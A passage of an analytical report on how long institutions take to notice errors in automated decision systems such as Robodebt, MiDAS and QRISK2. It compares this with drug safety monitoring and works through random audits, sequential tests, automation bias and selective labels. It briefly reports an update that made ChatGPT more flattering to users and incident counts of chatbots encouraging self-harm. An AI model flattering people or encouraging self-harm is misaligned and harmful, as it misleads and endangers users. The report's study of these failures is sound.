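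| MiDAS | October 2013 | By August 2014* | About April 2015* | By August 2015* | August 2015* |
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | 2009* | Some months before April 2016* | None known | April 2016* | May 2016 |
| Massachusetts essays | First half of 2025* | None known | Mid-July 2025 | Mid-July to early August 2025* | Early August 2025 |
| ICE recruits | After 29 July 2025* | Mid-autumn 2025* | None known | Mid-autumn 2025* | Soon afterwards* |
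| Medicare trial | 1 January 2026 (launch) | December 2025* | By 17 March 2026* | February 2026 for delays, none for wrong refusals | Still running |

The stop date for MiDAS is when it stopped running unsupervised, which was September 2015 according to Charette and August 2015 according to Government Technology. The stop date for QRISK2 is the month TPP switched the tool off. Working scores returned in June.

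For the five finished cases, we can divide the total into the time before anyone is known to have had a warning and the time after it:

| Case | Without a known warning | After a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | None | 55 months |
| MiDAS | Up to 10 months | At least 12 months |
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | 6 to 7 years | Some months |
| Massachusetts essays | A few months at most | About 3 weeks |
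| ICE recruits | 1 to 3 months | Probably short |

Better detection could not have helped with Robodebt, because the flaw had been documented before the first debt was issued. It might have helped to bar the scheme from starting until someone had answered the legal objection. With MiDAS, somebody needed to follow up a known data fault. QRISK2 is the only long case in which the error lasted mostly because nobody knew about it, and the only one in which a routine test would clearly have saved years.

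An institution can be warned of an error without recognizing it, so the right-hand column includes some detection lag. The column also makes institutions that leave few records look better. An inquiry with the power to demand emails, like Australia's Royal Commission, will find earlier warnings than a reporter with two anonymous sources. Even the Royal Commission wrote that direct evidence was "so lacking" that it had to reconstruct events from emails and briefs. An equally thorough investigation of the ICE case might find that someone had raised the problem in August.

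Robodebt and MiDAS are relevant to AI even though neither seems to have used machine learning. Managers can disregard a complaint about a trained model as easily as one about a formula, and both kinds of system repeat a mistake across many cases. A trained model also depends, as QRISK2 did, on somebody translating records into its inputs correctly. The comparison is weaker for the period before anyone knows of an error. Mason could read the averaging rule and see that it was unlawful, but nobody can read a trained model's weights that way. Warnings before launch are therefore likely to be rarer for machine learning, and more of the lag may pass before anyone knows of the error.

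### Errors that people can check

The essay and résumé errors surfaced within months, and in both cases a person could compare the output with its source. The teacher had the essay next to the score, and anyone who opened a recruit's file could see that a compliance officer was not a police officer. Similarly, the other side in a lawsuit can check whether a case cited in a lawyer's filing is invented. But people reading a decision about risk or eligibility often have nothing to compare it with.

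But the longer cases do not fit this division neatly. GPs could have checked a QRISK2 score against the online version, but an ordinary-looking score gave them no reason to. Robodebt claimants could in principle have checked their debts against payslips showing what they earned each fortnight. But the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who received a demand in 2016 might have needed payslips from five or six years earlier. In Michigan, the people accused knew whether they had lied, but the state's audit found that the agency needed to explain better why it had accused them.

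Whether somebody sees the source alongside the output and has a reason to compare them seems to matter more than whether a source exists. Institutions can influence this through what they tell the people affected. A debt letter that listed the income assumed for each fortnight would have let a claimant spot A$500 of assumed income in a month when they had no work. A refusal that states the facts behind it is easier to check than one that gives only a score.

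A good check also makes a single report more useful. An essay with a score of zero out of seven is almost complete evidence by itself, and one school's report may have been enough for the state to investigate, so k in the formula would be close to 1. But MiDAS's victims could tell at once that the accusations were false, and the system still ran unsupervised for 22 months. Checkable errors probably produce a convincing warning sooner, but the institution still has to act on it.

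The evidence for even that much is thin. The two quick cases are also the two most recent finished ones, and they harmed fewer people than the three long ones. Neither institution in the quick cases had much to gain from the mistake, whereas Robodebt brought in money for the government. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

### Why famous cases give no average lag

The five finished cases lasted an average of about 33 months from onset to stop, or about 21 months without QRISK2. Neither average is a reliable estimate of the typical lag, because the cases were chosen to include both long and short lags.

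Collecting more well-known cases would not solve the problem, because governments hold inquiries into errors that lasted a long time and hurt many people, while errors reversed within a day or so rarely make the news. This bias makes the typical lag look too long, whereas right truncation makes it look too short, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Truncation is especially severe for recent cases, so the short lags in Massachusetts and at ICE are no evidence that institutions now find errors faster than Australia or Michigan did a decade ago.

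To estimate an average, researchers would need to start from a list of systems rather than a list of scandals, as Doernberg and colleagues started from a list of newly approved drugs. They could track every automated decision system that a government began to use in a given year, each for the same length of time, and record every error with the dates of the first warning and the correction. They would also have to test a random sample of decisions from the systems with no known errors, since a calculator like QRISK2 would have looked faultless for its first six years.

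## Experiments and monitoring studies on finding errors sooner

Testing a random sample of decisions can also help an institution find a fault sooner. Suppose the invented benefits agency picks 20 of its 1,000 decisions a day at random, and experienced staff decide them again without seeing the model's answer. If the model gets 0.5% of decisions wrong, the staff find one error every ten days on average and the third after 30 days. By then the model has made 150 wrong decisions. If the agency relied on complaints alone, it would take 120 days to learn of three errors, and the model would have made 600 wrong decisions by then.

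If staff check n decisions a day, the average wait for k errors is k/(n·p), which doesn't depend on how many decisions the agency makes. A small office that makes 100 decisions a day and checks 20 of them would also wait 30 days, but it would have made only 15 wrong decisions in that time. Half the time the third error turns up within 27 days, and one time in twenty it takes more than 63.

An audit helps most with errors that people rarely notice. If only 1% of affected claimants notice a fault, three complaints take 1,200 days to arrive, while the audit still takes 30 days. If people complained about 6% of errors, the typical reporting rate for drug reactions, three complaints would arrive in ten days and the audit would add little.

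These figures are only calculations. No published trial seems to compare how soon agencies recognised faults with and without such audits, although some governments do audit at random. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the reviews in SNAP, the US food benefits programme. Each month, state officials recheck the files of a random sample of households that receive benefits, re-interview them and collect new information. Officials use the reviews to estimate each state's yearly error rate, so speed matters less. In November 2026, the latest public records still covered the 2024 fiscal year. The sample also can't reveal wrongful refusals, because it includes only households that receive benefits.

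*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays that an AI had called normal, because reports of harm would probably be too rare to rely on.

### Checking the likeliest errors first

The agency could find errors faster by checking the files most likely to be wrong. Suppose that people with irregular earnings are 10% of claimants and suffer all the wrong decisions, so that the model gets 5% of their cases wrong. If the staff took all 20 files from this group, they would find an error a day. But they would have to know in advance which group to check:

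| How staff choose 20 files a day | Average wait if the fault affects irregular earners | Average wait if it affects another group of the same size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at random | 30 days | 30 days |
| Half at random, half from irregular earners | 5 days | 60 days |
| All from irregular earners | 3 days | No detection |

Keeping part of the sample random protects the agency if it guesses wrong about where errors occur, and gives it unbiased records for learning where they do. Many US states already use predictive models to choose SNAP cases for review, and the model Chohlas-Wood tested was trained on the random reviews.

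Chohlas-Wood simulated a further step, in which a language model reads each file before payment and flags specific discrepancies for staff to check. Under the main assumptions, relying on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags. The simulation assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that staff would correct 80% of the real errors they checked. Nobody has yet shown that a system for SNAP can perform this well. Such a system also couldn't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

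### Telling a fault from ordinary errors

Three errors are weak evidence of a new fault if a system always makes some. Suppose the agency's audits normally find 2% of decisions wrong, and a fault raises this to 4%. If the agency audits 20 files a day, auditors will find a third error after seven or eight days on average even without the fault.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, deals with this. After each file, the staff update a score, which is the probability of the results so far if the error rate is 4%, divided by their probability if it is 2%.

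The score starts at 1. A wrong decision is twice as likely at a 4% error rate as at 2%, so each one doubles the score. A correct decision is slightly less likely at 4%, so each one multiplies the score by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. About 34 correct decisions cancel out one wrong one.

The agency then chooses how often it is willing to be wrong. Say it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rate is 2%, and a 5% risk of missing the problem when the rate is 4%. The staff raise an alarm when the score reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and conclude that the rate is normal when it falls to 1/19. Until then they keep checking files:

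| Files checked so far | Raise an alarm at | Conclude that the rate is normal at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8 errors or more | Too early |
| 200 | 10 errors or more | 1 error or none |
| 300 | 13 errors or more | 4 errors or fewer |
| 400 | 16 errors or more | 7 errors or fewer |

Logarithms give the average length of the test. Each wrong decision adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the log of the score, and each correct one subtracts 0.0206. If the true rate is 4%, the average change per file is

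0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.00793

The log of the score ends at ln 19 = 2.94 in 95% of cases and at −2.94 in the other 5%, so it averages 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.00793 gives 334 files, or 17 days. By then the model has made about 330 more wrong decisions than usual. The true average is slightly longer, because the last file usually takes the score a little past the limit.

A test with the number of files fixed in advance would need about 760 files, or 38 days, to distinguish the same two risks. Smaller changes take much longer to confirm. Distinguishing a 3% rate from a 2% rate would take about 1,200 files on average, or 60 days.

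The calculation assumes that the fault is present when the test begins. If the fault starts partway through, earlier good results will have lowered the score, which delays the alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by never letting the score fall below its starting value. Several of the medical AI studies below use CUSUM charts.

### The cost of false alarms

When nothing is wrong, the agency's test takes 418 files on average, or 21 days, and has a 5% chance of ending in a false alarm. If the staff start a new test whenever one ends, they can expect a false alarm about every 14 months, which is manageable for one system. But if the agency ran a separate test for each of 20 groups of claimants, with 20 files a day per group, it could expect a false alarm about every three weeks.

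Reducing the risk of a false alarm from 5% to 1% would raise the average time to detect a 4% error rate from 17 to 26 days. In return, each test would produce a false alarm only about once in six years. The extra nine days would allow about 190 wrong decisions beyond the usual number. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work an investigation takes and how badly a wrong decision hurts someone.

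Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, found a similarly favourable trade-off in simulated patient data. They used CUSUM charts to look for growing differences between groups in a model's error rates. Raising the alarm threshold reduced false alarms from 59 to 11, and the charts still detected 38 of the 48 real changes, down from 41. But the results depended much more on the simulated set of patients than on the disease the model predicted. A threshold that suits one hospital's patients may therefore produce too many or too few alarms at another.

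### Searching health records for drug harms

Drug safety researchers have the most experience of looking for harm without waiting for reports. *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, by Coste, Wong and colleagues, reviewed 101 studies that used routine health records this way. No method was best in every case, but methods that compare the same patient at different times did fairly well.

Two methods designed for repeated testing did badly in an American evaluation from 2011. One was a version of Wald's test that doesn't require anyone to choose the raised rate in advance. The evaluation measured how often a method ranked a known drug reaction above a drug paired with an illness it doesn't cause. Guessing would score 0.5, and these methods scored between 0.23 and 0.38. Too little data would normally push a score towards 0.5, so some bias probably made harmless drugs look dangerous. A sequential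 test can quickly confirm that patients on a drug are sicker than expected, but the cause may be that they were already sicker before they took it.

The review left out vaccines, which raise different problems, so the poor scores may not apply to them. Researchers have used British GP records to monitor vaccines in near real time. The review also shows that researchers have paid little attention to speed. Most studies that measured performance reported how well a method separated real reactions from harmless pairings, and time to detection was not among the measures the review listed.

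*Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* did account for timing, by searching British health records for 30 illnesses in the 30 days after an antibiotic prescription. Where there was enough data, the search flagged 57% of the drug and illness pairings that were known reactions and wrongly flagged 23% of those that were not. Fewer than half of the pairings had enough data, even though the records for 2017 and 2018 included more than 120,000 people who had taken one class of antibiotics and 34,000 who had taken another.

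It flagged five reactions in the 1990s records before they were added to the drugs' labels. One was atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after clarithromycin. Two others are less convincing because they link antibiotics with pneumonia and with cellulitis, a skin infection, and doctors prescribe antibiotics for both. A patient may therefore have had the infection before taking the drug, even if the diagnosis came later. Comparing the drugs with another antibiotic, amoxicillin, reduced the share of wrong flags from 23% to 11%, but also the share of known reactions found from 57% to 18%.

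An active search can also lag behind other sources, as this one did with tendinitis after ciprofloxacin. The researchers tested no records from between 1998 and 2017, so the actual delay could be anything up to two decades. An earlier study cited in the paper tried the same approach on three recently approved drugs. It found all the harms that appear soon after treatment but missed some of the slower ones.

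### Alarms for changed data

Monitoring of AI systems often looks for changes in the data a model receives, known as input drift. This is easier than looking for wrong decisions because nobody has to work out the right answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for separate tests of whether the data have changed and whether the model has become less accurate. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

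The benefits agency would need both tests. An input alarm could go off because more self-employed people applied, even if the model handled their claims correctly. It could also fail to go off after a new law made some of the model's answers wrong, because the claims might look the same as before. An alarm that compares new data with data from the launch would also miss a fault present since launch.

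Some simple alarms have worked in practice. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms. A weekly email lists how often each algorithm ran, and for two of them the count fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to the scans, so the system no longer sent them to the algorithm. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

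A weekly count could reveal such a failure within about a week, although Cook and colleagues don't give the actual delays. The two algorithms usually ran around 30 times a week, so a week with no runs was very unlikely to happen by chance. Another of the clinic's algorithms runs about three times a week, so it would have no runs by chance in about one week in 20. More importantly, a count of outputs can show that an algorithm has stopped, but not that its answers are wrong.

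Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitored the AI's answers themselves. They ran old chest X-rays from two British hospital trusts through two commercial AI products, using a monitoring platform whose maker took part in the study. For each kind of finding, they used a CUSUM chart to check whether the AI was reporting it more or less often than expected for patients of that age and sex. The limits allowed about a 5% chance of a false alarm per chart.

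Four findings triggered alarms, but the researchers did not have the correct diagnoses, so they couldn't tell whether the AI had become less accurate. Some of the alarms could also have been chance. A product that looked for 20 findings would need 40 charts, one for increases and one for decreases in each finding, and those charts could be expected to produce two false alarms. The results cover only one trust, because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the researchers tried to retrieve the other trust's data too late. An institution that deleted its logs that quickly would also struggle to work out when an error began.

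### Tests that need the right answer

Accuracy can't be measured directly until the right answers are known. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of this delay on a simulated model that made 300 predictions a day and gradually became less reliable. An alarm based on the share of positive predictions that were right went off soon after the decline began when outcomes were known immediately, but did not go off at all during the simulation when outcomes were delayed by a month.

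But the simulation covered only about 33 days, so with a month's delay almost no outcomes arrived before it ended. A longer run would probably have detected the decline about a month later than with immediate outcomes. The delay adds directly to the detection lag, which is a serious problem in mental health, where the paper describes a one-year wait for outcomes as realistic.

Sequential charts can detect errors quickly when the correct answers are available. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used a CUSUM chart to monitor the share of cancers that an AI found. It reports few false alarms and a short average delay, though again in a simulation.

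Dolin and colleagues propose ways to reduce the number of answers needed. One is to have experts check the cases where the model is least certain, since it is often wrong there. Another is to substitute an earlier result, such as whether a patient returns to hospital within 30 days instead of 90. Checking uncertain cases may miss faults if the model is confidently wrong, as the agency's model might be about irregular earnings. The paper proposes a research programme and does not measure how much sooner these methods would detect a fault.

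An audit avoids the delay when staff can work out the right answer from the file. They can do this for many benefit decisions, which depend on facts and rules. It is harder for a prediction about the next ten years, although staff could still check for errors in the software's calculation of the score, which were the problem with QRISK2.

### How often human reviewers catch errors

The audit figures assume that staff recognise every wrong decision they re-decide, but experiments suggest that people reviewing an AI's work often miss errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects several results from medicine. Doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in drafts. In another study, clinicians with the source document beside them found half of the omissions in the text they reviewed. Twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of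 missing words, an easier task because the surrounding text could reveal them.

If the agency's auditors caught only a quarter of errors, they would catch their third after 120 days on average, no sooner than the third complaint. If they caught a third of errors, it would take 90 days. The quality of the check therefore matters as much as its size, and the agency could measure that quality by secretly including some decisions it knows are wrong.

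Human checking can work much better. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, cites a study in which human reviewers reduced clinically significant errors in computer-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A garbled word in a transcript is probably easier to notice than a plausible but wrong answer.

Reviewers miss some errors because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting contradictory information. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, AI advice improved overall performance but in about 7% of cases led participants into errors they would have been unlikely to make alone. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them worse.

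In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions than those who could simply reject them. Participants sceptical of AI found more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. An agency might therefore let auditors mark a decision as wrong with one click and have someone else correct it.

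All the participants saw the suggestion before they answered, so the experiment can't show how many more errors they would have found by working out the figure first. For audits, the indirect evidence favours hiding the model's answer, though staff would then have to decide each case from scratch.

Reviewers' habits may also change over time. Luis and colleagues asked radiology staff to accept or reject AI findings in ten sessions over three months. They estimated from a statistical model that agreement with the AI rose from about 70% to 83% at one trust and stayed level at the other. The staff whose agreement rose were trainee doctors who fitted the reviews around their clinical work, while those at the other trust were experienced radiographers with time set aside. The increase may reflect automation bias or justified confidence in the AI. With only four readers at each trust, it could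 also be specific to those people.

Showing reviewers fewer AI answers also has a drawback. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that withheld some of its predictions from clinicians. This reduced the overall harm from automation bias but led to more false negatives, where clinicians missed a condition the patient had.

An AI reviewer could check many more decisions than people can, but it needs to consult the evidence. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers planted errors in drafts about company accounts and had an AI model check the drafts. The model caught none of the faulty drafts with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

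AI reviewers are particularly weak at noticing missing information. One AI judge in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* flagged 91% of medical notes that contained invented or altered facts, but only 20% of notes that left out an important fact. It helped to list the facts in the source first and then check the note for each one, but even the best method in the study caught little more than a third of notes with omissions at a tolerable rate of false alarms. An AI reviewer might therefore be poor at noticing that a refusal had ignored a claimant's payslips, unless it first listed the evidence in the file.

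### Which measures have the best evidence

The table ranks the measures by how well the evidence shows that they shorten detection lag. An asterisk marks those supported only by calculation or simulation:

| Measure | Evidence that it saves time | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Counting outputs and overdue decisions | Exposed two stopped algorithms at the Mayo Clinic and a backlog in Medicare's trial within about three weeks | Finds missing or late decisions, not wrong ones |
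| 2. Searching outcome records | Flagged five drug reactions before they were on labels, two of them doubtful | Misses many known reactions, and the evidence is about medicines |
| 3. Sequential tests of accuracy* | Short delays in simulations with prompt outcomes | Any delay in learning the outcome adds to the lag |
| 4. Blind random audits* | 30 days instead of 120 in the invented agency | Depends on how many errors the auditors recognise |
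| 5. Targeted audits and AI flags before payment* | Three to five days if the agency targets the right group | A wrong guess can make detection slower |
| 6. Alarms for changed data | None for wrong decisions | Data can change without errors, and errors can occur without a change in data |
| 7. Routine review by people who see the AI's answer | None for recognising a fault in the system | Reviewers miss many errors and may correct others without reporting them |

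The first measure ranks highest because institutions have used it on working systems, but it would not have helped the benefits agency, whose model issued its wrong refusals on time. Random audits can find kinds of error that the agency has not thought of, but they rank lower because nobody seems to have measured how quickly they find errors.

An agency with good records could test an audit on a fault it has already found. It would sample 20 decisions a day from before and after the fault began, have staff who don't know about the fault decide those cases again, and note when the sequential test raises an alarm. Comparing that date with the date the agency recognised the fault would show how much time the audit might have saved. Drug safety researchers have tested their statistical methods on old reports in a similar way.

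## How AI errors surface differently from drug harms

Balendran and colleagues draw five lessons for AI from drug safety: keep evaluating a system after approval, collect reports from anyone who comes into contact with it, describe data and models in standard terms, investigate what caused each error, and tell users about known errors. They wrote with hospitals in mind but think the lessons apply elsewhere.

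Drug safety relies on someone noticing a harm and connecting it with a product. A patient who suddenly loses sight in one eye knows that something is wrong, and the suspect medicine comes in a box labelled with its name and batch number. A person who gets a letter refusing a loan may not know that the refusal is a mistake, or that software was involved.

### Not knowing that software was involved

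In a survey of 3,513 UK adults in late 2024, 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 24% knew of AI that judges loan eligibility and 18% knew of AI that assesses welfare claims, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. Americans seem more aware that AI is used in credit decisions. In Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), 52% of 4,073 adults believed that financial companies use AI to approve or reject applications, but only 16% said they had experienced an automated credit decision themselves. Some of the rest had probably not applied for credit recently, so the gap doesn't show how many people had an automated decision without realising it.

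People can contest a wrong refusal without knowing that a model made it, but a clerk may then treat the complaint as one caseworker's mistake and not group it with others about the same system. EMA's rules require a drug report to name a suspect medicine, and many complaints about automated decisions would not meet an equivalent requirement to name the system. The hypothetical benefits agency knows which system handled each claim, though, so its staff can add the name.

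*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems for decisions about people to inform those people. For areas such as credit and benefits, the duty starts in December 2027, after the delay described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Notices should make complaints easier to sort, but they will help less when people can't tell whether the decision was wrong.

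### Errors that leave no symptom

A patient whom a program wrongly leaves off a referral list feels no different the next day. If a tumour turns up two years later, the doctor treating it has little reason to ask how the hospital ranked an old referral. Staff may also fail to report what they do notice. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al.) describes a hypothetical triage program that doctors find useless and ignore. Nobody files a report, because being unhelpful does not count as a malfunction.

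Even an institution that looks for such errors may lack the evidence to find them. Suppose a lender's model approves 900 of 1,000 applicants and refuses the other 100, who all have irregular earnings. Of the 900 borrowers, 45 (5%) default. If 5% of the refused applicants would also have defaulted, the lender has turned away 95 good customers. If 60% would have, most of the refusals were sensible. The lender's records are the same in both cases, because the refused applicants had no loan to repay or default on.

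In the selective labels problem, an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge may learn what released defendants go on to do but never what detained defendants would have done. It also cites research showing that testing a credit model only on approved applicants misstates its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Retraining doesn't help if the new data come from the same approvals. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) includes an extreme example in which the decision-maker sees only good outcomes under every model in a range.

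Missing outcomes can also make a bad model look good. Suppose 2,000 patients come to a hospital with chest pain, and half have an abnormal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Of the patients with abnormal ECGs, 30% have a blocked artery. Doctors send 90% of all the patients with abnormal ECGs for an invasive test that settles the diagnosis. Of the patients with normal ECGs, only 10% have a blocked artery. Doctors test 90% of those with a blocked artery, because their symptoms or blood results are alarming, and 10% of those without one.

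| | Tested | Share of tested who are ill | Untested | Share of untested who are ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal ECG | 900 | 30% | 100 | 30% |
| Normal ECG | 180 | 50% | 820 | 1% |

A model trained only on tested patients will rate those with a normal ECG as higher risk than those with an abnormal one. It will look correct when checked against the hospital's records, because only tested patients have a diagnosis on file. But among untested patients, whose missed diagnoses are most likely to go unnoticed, those with an abnormal ECG are at higher risk.

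Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) describe this mechanism in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* and report signs of it in emergency patients. Using data from patients who had undergone the invasive test, they trained three ECG models to predict who would then need a procedure to restore blood flow. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients they scored 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

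The two results are not strictly comparable, because the second measured serious heart events within 30 days. But the ECG evidently contains information about those events. Models trained on kinds of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. A hospital that monitored only its tested patients could run the faulty models for years without an alarm.

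The lender could learn more by approving 20 of the refused applicants at random. It would expect one default if these applicants were as safe as its other borrowers, and 12 if 60% of them were bad risks. It would still have to wait to see whether they repaid the loans, and a hospital can't lightly order invasive tests for randomly chosen patients.

Researchers have also compared lenient and strict human decision-makers, because the lenient ones' records show what happens to people the strict ones would refuse. This comparison isn't possible when a single model applies one threshold to everybody. Where nothing else is possible, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements of how a patient would have fared, but these are informed guesses. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans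 make the decisions*, describes newer statistical methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried in criminal justice.

Wrong refusals are easier to find in benefits decisions because eligibility usually depends on facts and rules. An auditor can check those without knowing what would have happened if the claim had been approved.

### The institution that erred has the records

When a drug causes harm, the patient, the doctor and the manufacturer each have some of the evidence, and any of them can report it. When an automated system refuses an application, the bank or agency usually holds the application, the model's output and any complaints, and it may owe compensation if it finds a fault. Drug companies have a similar conflict of interest, but doctors can see their patients without the company's help. Privacy also makes medical AI harder for outsiders to study. Balendran and colleagues note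 that drug safety studies can use records with the identities removed, whereas analysing an AI system requires access to patients' health records.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act makes the organisation that uses a high-risk system responsible for monitoring it. According to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, the authorities that receive reports of serious incidents have no duty to combine or publish them. A Danish report about a credit model might therefore stay in Denmark, whereas one about semaglutide is combined with reports from the rest of Europe.

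*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses government-run reporting for AI and notes that some existing schemes accept confidential reports. In US aviation, people who voluntarily report safety problems get limited immunity from enforcement. Similar protection could encourage caseworkers to report that they approved a model's wrong refusals, but only once they recognise that the refusals were wrong.

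### One name, many versions

A box of Ozempic bought this year should contain the same substance as one bought last year, but an AI product may change every month under the same name. In April 2025, for example, an update made ChatGPT more flattering to users. Balendran and colleagues therefore want reports to include the product's version, the hardware, and the software that prepared the data.

Suppose the ombudsman's 100 complaints about the benefits system span a year of monthly updates, and 10 of the 12 about ignored income evidence concern the latest version. Those 10 make up 40% of the 25 complaints about that version, while the other 2 make up 3% of the 75 about earlier versions. Counting by version makes the fault easier to notice and helps to date it. The agency can look up the version from the decision's date and reference number, so claimants don't need to know it.

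Counting by version also splits the complaints into small groups. If complaints about a fault arrive every 40 days and a new version is released every 30 days, most versions will draw one complaint or none, even if they all share the fault. Staff need to be able to combine the counts for neighbouring versions.

Drug regulators have a method for a similar problem, a bad batch of a familiar medicine. Pinheiro and colleagues looked for sudden rises in reports of harm from each medicine, compared with its own past, and detected 8 of 13 past quality defects. Nobody had to report that the product was defective. An agency could watch for similar rises in the complaints it receives.

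According to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, most medical AI in use is effectively "locked", meaning it does not keep learning, so versions matter less in medicine for now. But a locked model can still go wrong when something around it changes, such as the software that feeds it patients' records. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every quarter on significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use.

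Frequent updating makes AI errors easier to correct. When a regulator changes a drug's label, the correction depends on doctors reading it. An AI supplier can replace a faulty model for every user in a day, although a bad update spreads just as fast.

Until a fix is ready, a warning can help staff catch errors. Balendran and colleagues propose a document like a drug leaflet, listing known errors by frequency and by group. A drug reaction is "uncommon" if it affects between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 people, and "common" if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. On that scale, the benefits model's errors would be uncommon overall, at 0.5%, but common among claimants with irregular earnings, at 5%. A caseworker who knew only the overall rate would have little reason to check those claimants' cases more carefully.

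### Exact counts of decisions

Drug regulators often have to estimate how many people took a medicine. An automated system can log every decision, so the agency can know exactly how many people were exposed to it, broken down by date, version and type of claimant.

Outsiders rarely get such figures. Abraham and colleagues could use the miles driven by self-driving cars, because companies report them to California. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the popularity of eight programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

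Mengesha and colleagues recommend first writing down a precise question in the form "among these people exposed in this way, how many harms per period?" For the agency, this might be "among claimants with irregular earnings whom the model assesses, how many does it wrongly refuse each month?" The log shows exactly how many claimants were assessed, but somebody still has to find the wrong refusals. If some are missed, the calculated error rate will be too low.

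Their example shows how much a count can depend on what companies disclose. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The minimum count was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 figure came from only 12 entries, six of which described individual people. Most of the total presumably came from entries that summarised many conversations, including one that drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

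### Replay as a test of cause

Giving a patient a suspect drug again can be dangerous, but investigators can replay an AI system's past decision without harming anyone, provided the test run can't trigger a real refusal or payment.

An investigator at the benefits agency could run a claim refused in April through the February version, which approves it, and the March version, which refuses it, showing that the update changed the decision. The investigator could then replace the claimant's uneven monthly earnings with equal amounts with the same total. If the March version now approves the claim, the fault lies in how it handles irregular earnings. A doctor can never observe the same patient over the same month both with and without the drug.

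Balendran and colleagues call the first step a reproducibility test. They also recommend ablation studies, in which investigators examine what each part of a system contributed. For a wrong scan result, investigators might substitute an image from a different scanner, then bypass the software that cleans up the image, then ask another doctor to interpret the output. Balendran and colleagues warn that without this work, a hospital may switch off a useful system that it could have repaired.

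Replay shows what changed a decision, but not which decision was right. For a benefit claim, the law can settle which was right. But if a new credit model refuses someone the old one would have approved, the lender still doesn't know whether that person would have repaid.

The test fails if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. If only the current version is available and it approves the claim, the result doesn't show whether the old version was at fault or the agency recorded the inputs wrongly. Agencies can guard against this by requiring suppliers to keep every version in working order.

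Missing inputs are a problem too. Article 26 requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is shorter than many detection lags. If the benefits agency kept its logs for exactly six months and recognised the fault on 15 October, it would already have deleted the logs from before 15 April. It could not replay claims from the first six weeks of the fault or use its logs to find the people it wrongly refused then. Logs may also omit factors that affected the result, such as the conditions in a clinic when a nurse took a photograph.

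Random outputs make a single replay unreliable. Suppose the old version refuses a certain claim in 30% of runs and the new one in 60%. If an investigator runs each version once, there is only a 42% chance that the old one approves the claim and the new one refuses it, and a 12% chance of the reverse. The investigator would need about 40 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Even then, the old version's usual refusal rate would account for half of the new version's refusals. For any one claimant, the investigator can say only that the update doubled the risk of refusal, and drug safety researchers are usually in the same position.

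### When many institutions share a model

Suppose ten agencies the size of the invented one buy the same model, with the same fault. Each receives one correct complaint every 40 days, so together they receive one every four days. If somebody reads all the complaints together, the third arrives after 12 days on average, by which time the ten agencies have made 600 wrong decisions. If each agency waits for three complaints of its own, the third takes 120 days on average, and the agencies make 6,000 wrong decisions.

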